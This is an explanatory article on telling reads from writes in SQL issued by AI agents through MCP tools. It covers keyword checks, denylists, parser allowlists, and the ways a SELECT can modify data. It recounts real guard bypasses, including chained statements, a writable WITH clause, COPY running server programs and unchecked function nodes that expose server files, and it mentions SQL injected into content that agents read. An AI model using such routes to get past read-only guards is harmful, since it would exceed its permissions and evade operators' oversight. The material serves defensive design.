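# Classifying AI agents' database and SQL calls by what they read and write

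## What does it mean for a database call to read or to write?

Classifying a database call means deciding, before the database runs it, whether the call will only fetch information or also change something. Database administrators have long had to make this distinction for people and ordinary programs. It now matters for AI systems too, because companies sell products in which a language model writes its own database commands and sends them through one general-purpose tool. Depending on the command and the permissions it runs with, that tool can count rows, delete a table or start a program on the server.

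### Databases and the agents that query them

A relational database keeps its data in tables, which have named columns and any number of rows. A shop's orders table, for example, might have columns for order number, customer, date and amount, and one row for each order. Programs work with tables by sending statements in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. A statement's type is the kind of command it is by its grammar. SELECT fetches rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE alters them, DELETE removes them, and DROP removes a whole table or another object. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, gives the example of a model that has to produce `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023` to find out how many orders there were in 2023.

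Databases group statements into transactions. The tutorial for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, uses the example of a bank transfer in which money leaves Alice's account and arrives in Bob's, and either both changes happen or neither does. BEGIN opens a transaction, COMMIT makes its changes permanent, and ROLLBACK discards them. PostgreSQL runs a statement sent without a BEGIN as its own transaction, according to Aalto University's course material, so a lone DELETE from an AI system is normally permanent as soon as it finishes.

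Every database connection, or session, runs under a role, which is an account with a set of permissions. A function is named code stored in the database that a statement can run by using its name. Functions normally run with the caller's permissions, but a function's owner can make it a definer's-rights function, which runs with the owner's permissions instead (PostgreSQL's keyword is SECURITY DEFINER). A trigger is a function that the database runs automatically whenever a certain operation, such as an INSERT or a DELETE, touches a particular table. According to PostgreSQL's glossary, which monolayer reprints, a trigger runs within the same transaction as the statement that set it off, and if the trigger fails, the statement fails too.

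An agent is a language model that repeatedly picks a tool, calls it, and uses the result to decide what to do next. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst who asks an agent to find anomalies in fourth-quarter sales by region. The agent plans and makes a series of tool calls (SQL queries, Python programs, file reads), then returns a chart, a table or a short report. An SQL tool call is one request from an agent to run SQL text on a database.

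Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the client is the application in which the agent runs. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification dated 28 July 2026, lists querying databases first among the things a tool may do. One of its sample tools, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a query as arguments. The only description of the query is "The SQL query to execute", so it can be any SQL text.

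### Why the label matters

The same specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications should show confirmation prompts. For a database agent, a prompt at every call would be a heavy burden. Dave and colleagues describe benchmark tasks in which an agent inspects the structure of the database, sends partial queries, looks at the intermediate results and repairs its own mistakes before it answers. That can easily take a dozen calls for one question, and a person who has to approve them all will probably stop reading the prompts.

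The usual compromise is to run reads automatically and ask a person before writes. A post on the protocol's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this as the most common use of the labels that servers attach to their tools. For example, a client might approve a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking, but show a dialog before running a destructive one. According to the same post, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and instead rely on sandboxing, which limits what the agent can reach.

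Where the compromise does apply, mislabeling a write as a read is much worse than the reverse. The write happens without anyone looking at it first, whereas a read mislabeled as a write only makes somebody click a button unnecessarily.

### The text of a statement and its effects

Only a call's text is certain to be available before it runs. The operator cares about the call's effects, meaning anything that is different after it has run, inside or outside the database. A side effect is any effect other than the result the call returns.

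The text of a database call usually indicates its effects but does not fully determine them. For example, a statement that deletes order number 7 removes one row if that order exists and changes nothing if it doesn't. If a developer has added a trigger that copies every deleted order into an archive table, the same statement also adds a row to that table. Similarly, the effects of a SELECT can depend on the functions it calls.

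It helps to have the kinds of effect in view, because "write" in everyday use covers only the first few of them.

- Rows. INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE exist to change them.
- Table definitions. A statement can add a column, rename a table or drop it, and in the last case the rows go too.
- Permissions. GRANT, in PostgreSQL's list of commands, defines access privileges. It leaves the business data as it was and changes who can alter that data tomorrow.
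- Session settings, such as the time zone or the order in which the database searches for a table name. A setting can outlast the call that made it. If the agent's next call reuses the connection, the same words may then refer to a different table.
- Counters and locks. A shop's database typically hands out order numbers from a counter, and each request moves the counter on. A lock makes other users wait until the transaction that holds it has ended.
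- Files on the server. PostgreSQL's LOAD command, for example, loads a shared library file, which is program code, into the running database.
- Programs and network connections. With enough privileges, SQL text can start another program on the server or open a connection to another machine.
- Other users' sessions. An administrator can cancel a colleague's query or cut the connection, and does so by sending SQL.
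- Resources: processor time, memory, disk space and, on cloud services that charge by use, money.
- Disclosure. Somebody, or some model, now has information that they did not have before.

ROLLBACK undoes only some of the effects on this list. In PostgreSQL it reverses changes to rows, table definitions and permissions. It does not restore a counter to its earlier value, recall a message already sent over the network, or undo the disclosure of a list of addresses that someone has read.

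The last two kinds also show why a read can't be defined as a call with no effects. Every query uses some processor time, and nearly every query discloses something. A read in the ordinary sense is a call whose only effects are the result it returns and the resources it uses. Whether such a call is acceptable is a separate question that depends on how much it uses and who receives the result. Wang and colleagues separate the two questions in their model of a data agent, whose policies specify both which tool calls are admissible and which data the agent may disclose in its outputs.

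### What readOnlyHint describes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) marks the distinction between reading and writing with `readOnlyHint`, one of several optional annotations that describe a tool's behavior. The protocol's official Python library, which reproduces the text of the specification's schema, defines a true value to mean that "the tool does not modify its environment". The default is false. Another annotation, `destructiveHint`, matters only for tools that are not read-only. It separates tools that may destroy something from those that only add, and its default is true. A client that follows these defaults therefore has to treat an unlabeled tool as one that may do damage. According to the protocol's blog, many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they honor the cautious defaults.

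It is unclear from that sentence whether "environment" includes an access log. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for the official C# library, is stricter. Under its definition, read-only tools have no side effects beyond the use of computing resources, and they do not create, update or delete data "in any system". A new log entry would therefore count as a change. An enormous query would not, because the definition explicitly excludes resource use, and neither would a query that discloses confidential data, because the definition does not mention disclosure.

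The hint is also limited because it is the server's own claim about itself. When the annotations were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. As a compromise, the protocol calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The July 2026 specification keeps the trust requirement. The protocol doesn't prevent a server's author from setting `readOnlyHint` to true on a tool that deletes files, and the blog post recommends network controls or sandboxing for developers who need a guarantee.

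The other limit matters more for SQL, because it remains even when the server is trustworthy. Each tool has one hint that covers every call to it. This can work for a tool named `list_orders`, which does much the same thing each time, but a tool like `execute_sql` does whatever its query argument contains. If it can run even one UPDATE, the correct value of the hint is false, and a client that relies on the hint will ask for confirmation before counting rows as well as before deleting them. A working group on annotations plans to discuss whether clients or servers should evaluate some annotations at runtime instead of declaring them in advance, which is closer to what an SQL tool needs. Until something like that exists, anyone who wants to treat the count and the deletion differently has to inspect each call.

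### Six calls to a shop database

Suppose a shop keeps its records in PostgreSQL, with 2 million rows in the orders table, and gives an agent a tool like `execute_sql`. Over a week, the agent sends these six calls.

| Call | Purpose | SQL text | First keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Count the open orders | `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'open'` | SELECT |
| B | Delete old orders and return them | `WITH old AS (DELETE FROM orders WHERE order_date < '2020-01-01' RETURNING *) SELECT * FROM old` | WITH |
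| C | Show a summary for customer 42 | `SELECT customer_summary(42)` | SELECT |
| D | Join the orders table to itself, with no condition | `SELECT * FROM orders a, orders b` | SELECT |
| E | List all customers' email addresses | `SELECT email FROM customers` | SELECT |
| F | Mark one order as shipped | `UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE order_id = 1001` | UPDATE |

Call A is a read in every sense. It returns one number and leaves the shop's data as it was.

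PostgreSQL's *Writable WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)* describes the feature that Call B relies on. A WITH clause normally names an intermediate result for use in the rest of the query, but it may also contain an INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE, with a RETURNING clause that passes the affected rows to the outer query. RETURNING produces a result set "just like the output of SELECT", as a contributor to the pgsql-docs mailing list put it. The agent therefore receives a table of old orders that looks exactly like a search result, even though the call has deleted those orders from the database.

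In call C, `customer_summary` is a definer's-rights function. The shop's developers wrote it so that support staff could see a customer's name and total spending without access to the underlying tables. To record who looked up which customer, the function also inserts a row in an access log each time it runs, although the word INSERT doesn't appear in the call. The caller doesn't need permission to write to the log because the function runs with its owner's permissions.

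Call D pairs every order with every order. With 2 million rows on each side, the result has 4 trillion rows, and a server producing a million rows per second would need about 46 days. An agent could send this call by accident if it left out the condition that specifies which rows belong together. Wang and colleagues point out that a language model has trouble estimating in advance how much work such a call will take, in part because it has little information about the size of the tables.

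Call E takes little compute and changes nothing in the database. But it puts every customer's email address into the text that the language model works from, and from there the addresses can end up in a report or in the input to another tool. Whether that is a problem depends on who asked and what they are allowed to see, which the statement doesn't include.

Call F changes one row, quite possibly because a member of staff told the agent to do exactly that.

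The simplest classifier uses the first keyword, treating SELECT as a read and UPDATE, DELETE and the like as writes. It gets A and F right. The first keyword isn't enough to classify B, because WITH can introduce a search or a deletion. C, D and E all begin with SELECT, so the classifier labels them as reads, like the count of open orders, and a system that runs reads automatically would run all three. The label is wrong for C, which adds a row to a table. It is correct for D and E as far as the shop's stored data goes, but both can still do harm, because D could occupy the server for weeks and E returns the whole customer list. The classifier would certainly hold back only F, the change to a single order, for a person to review.

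## What can be told from the text of a statement?

A guard is a program that inspects each statement before it runs and either sends it to the database or refuses it. It can therefore catch only effects that can be determined from the text, and how many it catches depends on how much of the statement's structure it recovers. The simplest guards check the first word. Others search the whole text for forbidden words. The most thorough parse the statement, breaking it into its grammatical parts as the database does before running it.

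### Checking the first word

Checking a statement's first word takes about one line of code. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, reproduces such a check from an MCP server published by ExecuteAutomation. The server's `read_query` tool strips spaces from the ends of the text and converts it to lower case. It then sends the statement straight to the database if it begins with "select" and refuses it otherwise.

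This check refuses some harmless statements. In PostgreSQL, `TABLE orders` selects every row of the orders table, and a query can also start with a parenthesis, a comment or the word WITH. A developer may well add WITH to the accepted words to avoid these refusals, but that would also allow call B, which deletes the shop's old orders from inside a WITH clause.

The check also accepts harmful statements, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-59333 with a severity of 8.1 out of 10. The OSV entry lists two causes. First, the check covers only the start of the first statement, but the library that sends the text to PostgreSQL allows several statements separated by semicolons. Second, a single SELECT can call functions, including built-in administrative ones that end other users' sessions. Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, demonstrated it by stopping someone else's long-running query. The entry lists every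 version up to 1.1.0 as affected and recommends refusing chained statements and giving the server's database account narrow permissions.

The mistake about chained statements turned up again nine months later in ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their MySQL or PostgreSQL servers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48774 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, ProxySQL's `run_sql_readonly` tool checked the first word against a list of permitted words and searched the whole text for forbidden fragments. It then sent everything over a connection that the developers had configured to run several statements at once. In a live test, a text that began with a SELECT also renamed a table. The tool reported that the SELECT had succeeded, and only a direct check of the database confirmed the rename. Version 3.0.9 fixes the flaw.

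Counting semicolons doesn't reliably fix this, because a quoted string can also contain one, for example in a search for customers whose delivery note includes a semicolon. The database can enforce a one-statement limit instead. PostgreSQL's simple query protocol accepts any number of statements in one text, but its extended protocol, which programs use to send a query separately from its parameters, accepts exactly one and returns an error for more. Glama's directory entry for *pg-guard-mcp*, a small MCP server, advertises enforcement "at the protocol and privilege level" in place of "parsing the query string and hoping". The one-statement limit prevents chaining, but the one statement can still be a DELETE, which is presumably why the entry also mentions privileges.

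### Searching for forbidden words

A guard with a denylist blocks whatever is on the list and permits everything else. On the shop's six calls, a denylist containing INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and DROP blocks B and F and allows the other four. The only write it misses is the log entry that call C's function makes.

A guard that searches for fragments such as "update" does less well on ordinary queries, because it matches letters without regard to grammar. It refuses `SELECT updated_at FROM orders` because the column name contains "update". Matching whole words solves that problem, but the guard would still refuse a search for orders with the note "please update my address", where the word appears as data.

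These refusals are only a nuisance. The more serious weakness is that a denylist must include every command that can change anything, for the specific database and version that the server runs, and the guard accepts any command its developers forgot. According to NVD, ProxySQL's list lacked the MySQL commands for renaming tables, changing settings, locking tables and ending other sessions. Blocking these commands would have limited the damage from the chained statements.

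AWS, Amazon's cloud division, disclosed two gaps of this kind in its open-source MCP server for PostgreSQL. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a bulletin dated 4 September, reports that an incomplete list of disallowed inputs could let an attacker change data despite the read-only restriction. *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, reports a worse flaw. PostgreSQL's COPY command moves data in bulk, and one form of it passes the data to a program on the database server's machine. The MCP server's default read-only mode allowed this form, so an attacker could run operating system commands. This second flaw affected only self-managed PostgreSQL servers, and only if the agent's role was a superuser or had permission to start programs. Version 1.1.7 of the MCP server fixed both flaws.

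Neither attack required an account. In both bulletins, the attacker puts SQL into content that the MCP server processes while a legitimate user is working with it. For instance, an agent that reads a customer's message might copy a statement from it into its next call. None of the six calls to the shop database is disguised, so a guard that handles them correctly may still fail against text written to get past it.

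AWS treats its list as one layer of defense and calls a database role with minimal privileges the strongest control. A developer can also use an allowlist, so that the guard refuses anything not listed. A forgotten entry then causes a needless refusal instead of an unnoticed write. But an allowlist of words wouldn't work, because table names, column names and quoted strings can contain almost any word. The guard first needs a parser to distinguish commands from names and data.

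### General-purpose parsers and SQL dialects

A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, in which every part of the statement is a node beneath the part that contains it. Simplified a little, the tree for call B looks like this:

```
SELECT
├─ WITH
│   └─ "old"
│       └─ DELETE
│           ├─ table: orders
│           ├─ condition: order_date < '2020-01-01'
│           └─ returning: all columns
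├─ columns: all
└─ from: old
```

The parse tree omits comments, capitalization and spacing, and represents quoted strings as constants, so a delivery note that contains the word "delete" is no longer mistaken for a deletion. Even a guard that uses a parser can mislabel a call if it checks only the top node. It would label call B a read because the top node is a SELECT, although the tree contains a deletion three levels further down.

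Developers who work with several kinds of database often use a general-purpose parser such as SQLGlot, an open-source Python library that covers many SQL dialects. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at JPMorganChase that turns questions into SQL. To improve accuracy, the agent uses SQLGlot to check that each candidate query is well formed, then executes the query and looks for suspicious results such as an empty table or an unusual number of rows. A DELETE statement can also be well formed, so developers need a separate set of rules to sort calls by effect with SQLGlot.

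Those rules also depend on the dialect. In PostgreSQL and Microsoft's SQL Server, SELECT with an INTO clause creates a table and fills it with the result. In Oracle's procedural language, it copies the result into a variable, and MySQL has a form that writes it to a file on the server.

Differences in punctuation are harder to notice and more dangerous. MySQL normally uses double quotes for strings, while PostgreSQL uses them for names. A backslash before a quotation mark makes the mark part of the string in MySQL but, by default, not in PostgreSQL, so the same string can end in different places. MySQL also executes the contents of specially marked comments that other databases skip. If the guard and the server follow different rules, the server can execute text that the guard classified as a string or a comment.

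A parser that covers many dialects will only partly support some statements. SQLGlot wraps some of these in a generic "command" node and continues without analyzing the text inside. A guard that searches the tree for DELETE nodes won't find one there, even if the text contains a DELETE. An allowlist works better here, because the generic node isn't on the list and the guard therefore refuses the statement.

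### The database's own parser

For PostgreSQL, a guard can avoid most of the disagreement by using the database's own parser. Ecosyste.ms' *pganalyze/libpg_query*, a directory record, describes libpg_query as a C library for using the PostgreSQL parser outside the server. A related Ruby library includes parts of PostgreSQL's source code. Its developers, in RubyDoc.info's *pg_query*, call this "slightly crazy" but "the only reliable way of parsing all valid PostgreSQL queries". Gaifax's *pglast* gives Python programs the same kind of access by presenting the tree that libpg_query extracts as a set of connected nodes, which a guard can visit one by one.

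The developers' claim of reliability is plausible because the guard and the server then run largely the same code, though they may run different versions of it. According to the pglast documentation, version 4 of the module targeted PostgreSQL 14. In January 2026, libpg_query's default branch was for PostgreSQL 17, although version 18 had come out in September 2025.

Using a parser older than the server is mostly harmless if the guard refuses what it can't parse, because it will then refuse new syntax. The danger is a statement that both versions accept but interpret differently. Settings can cause this even when the versions match. For example, PostgreSQL's `standard_conforming_strings` changes how a backslash inside ordinary quotation marks is interpreted, so the guard has to assume the same value as the server. Databases that imitate PostgreSQL, such as CockroachDB, have their own grammars,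 so parsing a statement with libpg_query doesn't guarantee that they will interpret it the same way.

### Which writes the grammar reveals

With a correct parse tree, a guard can detect many writes that a first-word check would miss or misclassify. The table uses PostgreSQL's grammar.

| Statement | What it does | What the tree contains |
|---|---|---|
| Call B | Deletes old orders and returns them | A DELETE node inside the WITH clause |
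| `SELECT * INTO old_orders FROM orders` | Creates a table and fills it | An INTO node under the SELECT |
| `SELECT * FROM orders FOR UPDATE` | Locks the rows it returns | A locking node under the SELECT |
| EXPLAIN ANALYZE in front of a DELETE | Carries out the deletion and reports how long each step took | An EXPLAIN node with its options, and the DELETE beneath it |
| COPY | Exports rows, loads rows, writes a file on the server or starts a program, depending on its form | A COPY node that gives the direction and the destination |
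| CALL | Runs a stored procedure | The procedure's name and arguments |
| DO | Runs a block of program code | The code, as one long string |

In PostgreSQL 18, a WITH clause can also hold a MERGE, which inserts, updates or deletes rows depending on whether they match another table, according to *WITH Queries (Common Table Expressions)*, begriffs open source's copy of the manual. A guard can't treat a write inside WITH as just an intermediate step. Data-modifying statements in WITH run exactly once and always to completion, however little of their output the outer query reads, according to a passage from the manual quoted on a PostgreSQL developers' mailing list in June 2026. If call B ended by selecting a single row from `old`, it would still delete every order from before 2020.

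Whether FOR UPDATE counts as a write depends on the definition. The statement leaves the data unchanged, but its locks block anyone else who tries to change the selected rows. PostgreSQL treats it partly as a write, requiring UPDATE permission and recording the locks in the stored rows. An agent that only answers questions doesn't need these locks, so a guard can refuse FOR UPDATE with little effect on the agent's work.

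EXPLAIN statements are easy to misclassify. Plain EXPLAIN shows how the database plans to carry out a statement, without running it. Adding ANALYZE makes the database run the statement and time it, so an agent investigating a slow DELETE has a reason to add it. A small project on PyPI, the Python package index, classifies statements from the pglast tree, "never string matching", so that a DELETE wrapped in EXPLAIN ANALYZE still counts as a write.

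CALL and DO differ from the rest of the table because the grammar shows that code will run but not what it will do. For CALL, the procedure's code is in the database and the statement contains only its name. For DO, the code is in the statement, but the SQL parser treats it as a string, and it can be in any of several programming languages. A guard can easily refuse both. The grammar also doesn't show what functions inside a SELECT will do, but a guard can't refuse them all because even `count` is a function. PostgreSQL's own classification doesn't help. When a user apparently expected a SELECT to count as data-modifying because it called a function that can have side effects, the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane replied on a project mailing list that "we don't do it that way".

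A name that looks like a table's may also belong to a view, which is a query stored in the database under its own name. The view may call functions that don't appear in the text of the agent's statement.

### An allowlist over the syntax tree

The strongest check of the text combines the server's own parser with an allowlist. Its steps are:

1. Parse the entire text with the parser of the database version in use. If parsing fails, refuse.
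2. Count the statements, and refuse unless there is exactly one.
3. Visit every node of the tree, including those inside subqueries, WITH clauses, conditions, sort orders and function arguments.
4. Refuse if any node's type is missing from a list of permitted types. For a read-only tool, the list covers SELECT and the parts of a search, such as joins, comparisons and constants. It leaves out INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, MERGE, COPY, CALL, DO, the INTO node and the locking node.
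5. Wherever a node names a function, at whatever depth, look the name up in a second list and refuse if it isn't there.
6. Send the server the same text that passed the check, with nothing added.

The order of the first two steps matters because the parser makes the count reliable. The fourth step handles call B wherever the deletion is, and it handles EXPLAIN without a special rule. If the list includes the EXPLAIN node, the guard accepts EXPLAIN ANALYZE in front of a search and refuses it in front of a DELETE. It also refuses a plain EXPLAIN of a DELETE, even though that would be harmless.

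Node types are sometimes too coarse for this, because the parser stores some distinctions in a node's fields. For example, exporting a table to the client and starting a program on the server both produce a COPY node, and only its fields differ. To permit only the export, a guard must also check those fields. Leaving COPY off the list of permitted types avoids the problem, and an agent can still read the rows with SELECT.

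With `count` as the only listed function, the procedure accepts the shop's calls A, D and E. It refuses B and F because of their DELETE and UPDATE nodes, and C because `customer_summary` is not listed. The result differs from the simple denylist's only for C. The procedure refuses C without any information about the access log, and would also refuse an unlisted function that only added two numbers.

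The function list also has gaps. PostgreSQL uses a function to carry out each operator, such as `+` or `<`, and users can define new operators, so a thorough guard needs rules for operators too. Functions in different schemas, the named compartments of a database, can have the same name, and a session setting determines which one PostgreSQL finds first. The guard checks only the name, so the list is safe only if nobody can make a listed name refer to a different function.

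### Postgres MCP Pro

The documentation for Postgres MCP Pro, an open-source server from Crystal DBA, is reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *crystaldba/postgres-mcp* and describes two modes. Unrestricted mode lets an agent read and write freely and is meant for development. Restricted mode, meant for production databases, runs statements in read-only transactions and limits their running time. It also parses the SQL with pglast before executing it, so that it can refuse commands that would end the read-only transaction early.

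In restricted mode, the guard also compares function calls with an allowlist, according to Callahan's *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (2026). The article appeared on Forkast, a news site that calls its writers "minds" and may well generate its articles by machine, so the details deserve some caution. The bypass itself is better supported. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026), published on 4 September with a severity of 9.2, reports that the guard didn't check function names in one type of node that can contain a function call, which let an attacker call functions that read arbitrary files on the server. The entry lists version 0.3.0 and all earlier versions as affected. Callahan reports that, as of early September, a fix was under review but no corrected version had been released.

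The parser produced a correct tree, but the guard skipped the name check at one kind of node, a failure of the fifth step above. The fix is to look up the name at every node that can hold a call. A developer can test this by going through the grammar and placing an unlisted function in each position that allows one. That is a limited job, whereas a denylist's developers have to anticipate every harmful command. But an allowlist can still let an unlisted function through if the code that walks the tree skips the check at any of these nodes.

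The read-only transaction gave no protection, since reading a file changes nothing. A database account without permission to read server files would have blocked the read. Crystal DBA's documentation calls a read-only database user "a good approach" but adds that many people find it cumbersome, which is partly why restricted mode exists. An operator who relied on the guard instead of a restricted account had no other protection against the file read when the guard failed.

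Allowlists also reject legitimate queries. Crystal DBA's documentation says that restricted mode errs on the side of safety "even though it may be inconvenient". Complex queries are probably refused more often, because a long analytical query uses more functions than a simple count and one unlisted function is enough for a refusal. A project listed on Glama that started from Postgres MCP Pro's code also refuses by default and returns errors that "an agent can read and act on". An agent that learns which function caused the refusal can often rewrite the query without it, in which case the refusal adds one extra call.

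Some queries have no such substitute. To find the shop's customers within ten kilometers of a warehouse, the agent may need a distance function from an add-on package, and someone has to decide whether to put that function on the list. That decision depends on what the function does when it runs, which the statement's grammar doesn't show.

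## How can a SELECT change something?

A SELECT can change something by calling a function that writes. The query includes the function's name but not its code. In PostgreSQL, a function can insert rows, drop a table or connect to another server, as long as the role it runs under has permission.

### Call C, step by step

Call C, `SELECT customer_summary(42)`, looks up a customer and records the lookup in an access log. Suppose the shop's developers later add a fraud check. A trigger on the log counts how often anyone has looked up each customer that day and stores the counts in the table `lookup_counts`. Once a customer's count reaches 20, the shop's website holds their orders for review.

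1. PostgreSQL parses the text, finds a SELECT with one function call in it, and checks that the agent's role may run `customer_summary`.
2. It runs the function under the role of the function's owner, because `customer_summary` is a definer's-rights function. The function reads customer 42's name and adds up their orders.
3. The function inserts a row in the access log. Each log row has a number that PostgreSQL takes from a counter, so the counter moves on by one.
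4. The insert fires the trigger. The trigger runs under the role that made the insert, which is the function's owner and not the agent's role.
5. The trigger raises customer 42's count in `lookup_counts` by one. If that table had its own trigger for updates, it would fire now.
6. The function returns its summary, and the agent receives one row. Because the agent didn't send a BEGIN, PostgreSQL commits the transaction, which makes both table changes permanent.

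Steps 4 and 5 follow the rules in *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, a page of the PostgreSQL manual. PostgreSQL does not directly limit how many triggers can set each other off in this way, so the programmer is responsible for preventing endless loops.

The one row that the agent receives doesn't show the writes. Listing the access log in the same statement wouldn't reveal them either, because a command can't see the changes it makes while it is running, according to PostgreSQL's *Visibility of Data Changes*. The new log row would appear only in the next query. An agent that sends only SELECTs could still get customer 42's orders held if it repeats the lookup while repairing a faulty report and brings the count to 20.

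An error in the trigger also cancels the lookup, because the two share a transaction. If someone renames `lookup_counts` and forgets to update the trigger, the agent gets an error instead of a summary. If the agent's client opens a transaction and then rolls it back, PostgreSQL removes the log row and restores the count, but it doesn't reset the counter that numbers the log rows, so the log has a gap in its numbering. PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that taking numbers back would make other transactions wait for each other.

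### How often the function runs

Call C runs `customer_summary` once. A query that applies the function to every row of the customers table runs it once per customer and adds that many rows to the log.

A function in a SELECT may also not run at all. Reshke (2026), in *PostgreSQL select-only CTE removal is too aggressive?*, wrote a function that inserts a row and called it from a SELECT inside a WITH clause. The rest of the query never used the result, and PostgreSQL left the call out of its plan. He suggested that the manual should mention this. Tom Lane replied that it follows directly from the manual's existing rule that PostgreSQL runs a SELECT inside WITH only as far as the outer query needs its output. The rule differs for call B, whose DELETE always runs to completion.

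Similarly, Microsoft's *User-defined functions* warns that the number of times a SQL Server query runs a function can vary with the plan the optimizer chooses. So even if a guard can determine exactly what a function writes, it may not be able to determine how many times the function will write it.

### How a SELECT reaches a trigger

Ordinary table triggers in PostgreSQL run on INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and TRUNCATE (which empties a table), but not on SELECT. The shop's developers couldn't use a trigger to log reads of the orders table, so they had to put the log entry in a function. A SELECT can fire a trigger only through a write, either inside a function, as in call C, or inside a WITH clause, as in call B.

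Call B deletes the orders from before 2020, which can affect other tables too. If each order has lines in a second table, the developers may have declared that deleting an order also deletes its lines. PostgreSQL carries out that rule with ordinary DELETE commands, so any DELETE triggers on the second table fire as well. A trigger that runs once per statement, rather than once per row, fires even if the statement affects no rows. So call B could add an entry to a table of cleanup runs even if the shop has no orders from before 2020.

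Triggers can also make a statement do less than its text suggests. A trigger that runs before a deletion can make PostgreSQL skip the row. Some developers use this to mark an order as deleted while keeping it in the table.

The result of call B also doesn't reliably show what the call changed. A reader of PostgreSQL's documentation reported a test in which a WITH clause deleted two of a table's four rows, but the final SELECT still listed all four. The SELECT read the table as it stood when the statement began. An agent that used such a query to check its own work would wrongly conclude that the deleted rows were still there.

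### Functions that the statement doesn't name

A function allowlist stops call C only because the function's name appears in the text. A function can run in several ways without its name appearing there.

Suppose a view called `customer_overview` calls the function `customer_summary` for every customer. When an agent selects from the view, its statement contains no function call, but PostgreSQL substitutes the view's stored query before running the statement. Each row of the result can then add a row to the access log. To catch this, a guard has to look up the view's definition and those of any views nested inside it.

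SQL Server counts certain built-in functions, such as the one that generates random numbers, as having side effects, so it doesn't allow them inside user-defined functions. As a workaround, Microsoft's *Create user-defined functions (Database Engine)* suggests putting the built-in function in a view and using the view instead. Generating a random number is harmless, but the example shows that even a database vendor's check can miss a function called through a view.

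**User-defined operators.** Developers can define an operator that runs a function, such as a symbol that calculates the distance between two addresses. The parse tree contains only the symbol and its two operands, so a guard has to find the function in the database's system tables. It also needs the operands' types, because one symbol can stand for different functions with different types. Custom conversions between data types can run functions in the same way. An operator that writes would be an odd design, though.

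A **row-security policy** is a condition attached to a table that determines which rows each user can see. According to PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the database evaluates the condition for each row as part of the query, normally before the query's own conditions. The condition can call functions, including definer's-rights functions.

Even call A, the count of open orders, could therefore write data. If a policy on the orders table called a function that recorded every row the policy hid, running the count could write up to 2 million rows. The effect would also depend on who ran the query, because superusers always bypass policies and a table's owner normally does. A developer who tested call A as the table's owner would therefore miss writes that the same query could cause when an agent ran it under its own role.

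A function can build SQL text from its arguments at run time and then execute it. A reporting function might take a table's name and count its rows, while a more general one might execute whatever text it receives. The guard's parser treats that text as a string constant, just like a customer's delivery note. Putting such a function on an allowlist lets the agent run any statement that the function's role may run, which defeats the purpose of the list.

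### Built-in functions with side effects

Even a new PostgreSQL database with no custom code has functions that change things. PostgreSQL's *System Administration Functions* documents most of the groups below. The functions for counters have their own page, and those for other databases belong to an add-on module.

| Group | Documented purpose | Who can use it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Counters | Take the next number, or set the counter to a chosen value | Roles with permission on the counter |
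| Settings | Change a setting for the current transaction or the rest of the session | Depends on the setting |
| Advisory locks | Lock something that the application defines, until the transaction or session ends | Any role |
| Other sessions | Cancel a running query or end a session | Any role, for sessions under its own account, with wider rights for administrators |
| Server control | Reload configuration files, start a backup, or turn a replica into a primary server | Superusers |
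| Replication | Create, advance or remove the markers that track which changes another system has received | Superusers and roles with the replication privilege |
| Server files | List directories and read files on the server's machine | Mostly superusers |
| Other databases | Send SQL text to another database and return the result | Depends on how an administrator has set up the module |

Some of these functions duplicate a command that a guard may already refuse. For example, one function does the same thing as the SET command, so an agent can still change settings if the guard refuses SET but permits the function.

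A role can end other sessions running under the same role without administrative privileges. If the agent and the shop's website share a database account, the agent can use a SELECT to disconnect the website. Giving the agent its own account removes this risk.

An advisory lock can outlast the SELECT that takes it. PostgreSQL holds a session-level lock until the program releases it or the session ends, which may be hours later if the agent's client keeps its connection open for later calls. Any other program that needs the same lock has to wait.

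According to the PostgreSQL documentation, PostgreSQL's file functions bypass all privilege checks inside the database. A role with full access to them can read any file that the server process can read, including the file that stores the table of authentication information. The flaw in Postgres MCP Pro exposed functions like these.

The difference between a read and a write can be slight. For example, two replication functions both return a list of recent changes to the database, but only one also moves a marker past those changes so that they won't be returned again. An agent that calls this one by mistake gets the answer it wanted, but the program that normally collects the changes misses them.

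A SELECT can change data in another database by calling a function that connects to it. According to PostgreSQL's *dblink* documentation, the remote statement is usually a SELECT but can be any statement that returns rows, including a DELETE with a RETURNING clause. Rolling back the local transaction doesn't undo the remote deletion.

But a guard shouldn't refuse every administrative function. The same chapter of the manual includes functions that report a table's size on disk. An agent could use one before a large join like call D and realize that the result would be enormous.

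### Oracle's purity rules

Unlike PostgreSQL, Oracle Database by default restricts what a function called from a SELECT can change. Oracle's *PL/SQL Functions that SQL Statements Can Invoke* lists "purity rules" for functions that SQL statements call. A function called from a SELECT can't modify any table, and neither can anything it calls. The function also can't commit a transaction, change session or system settings, or change table definitions.

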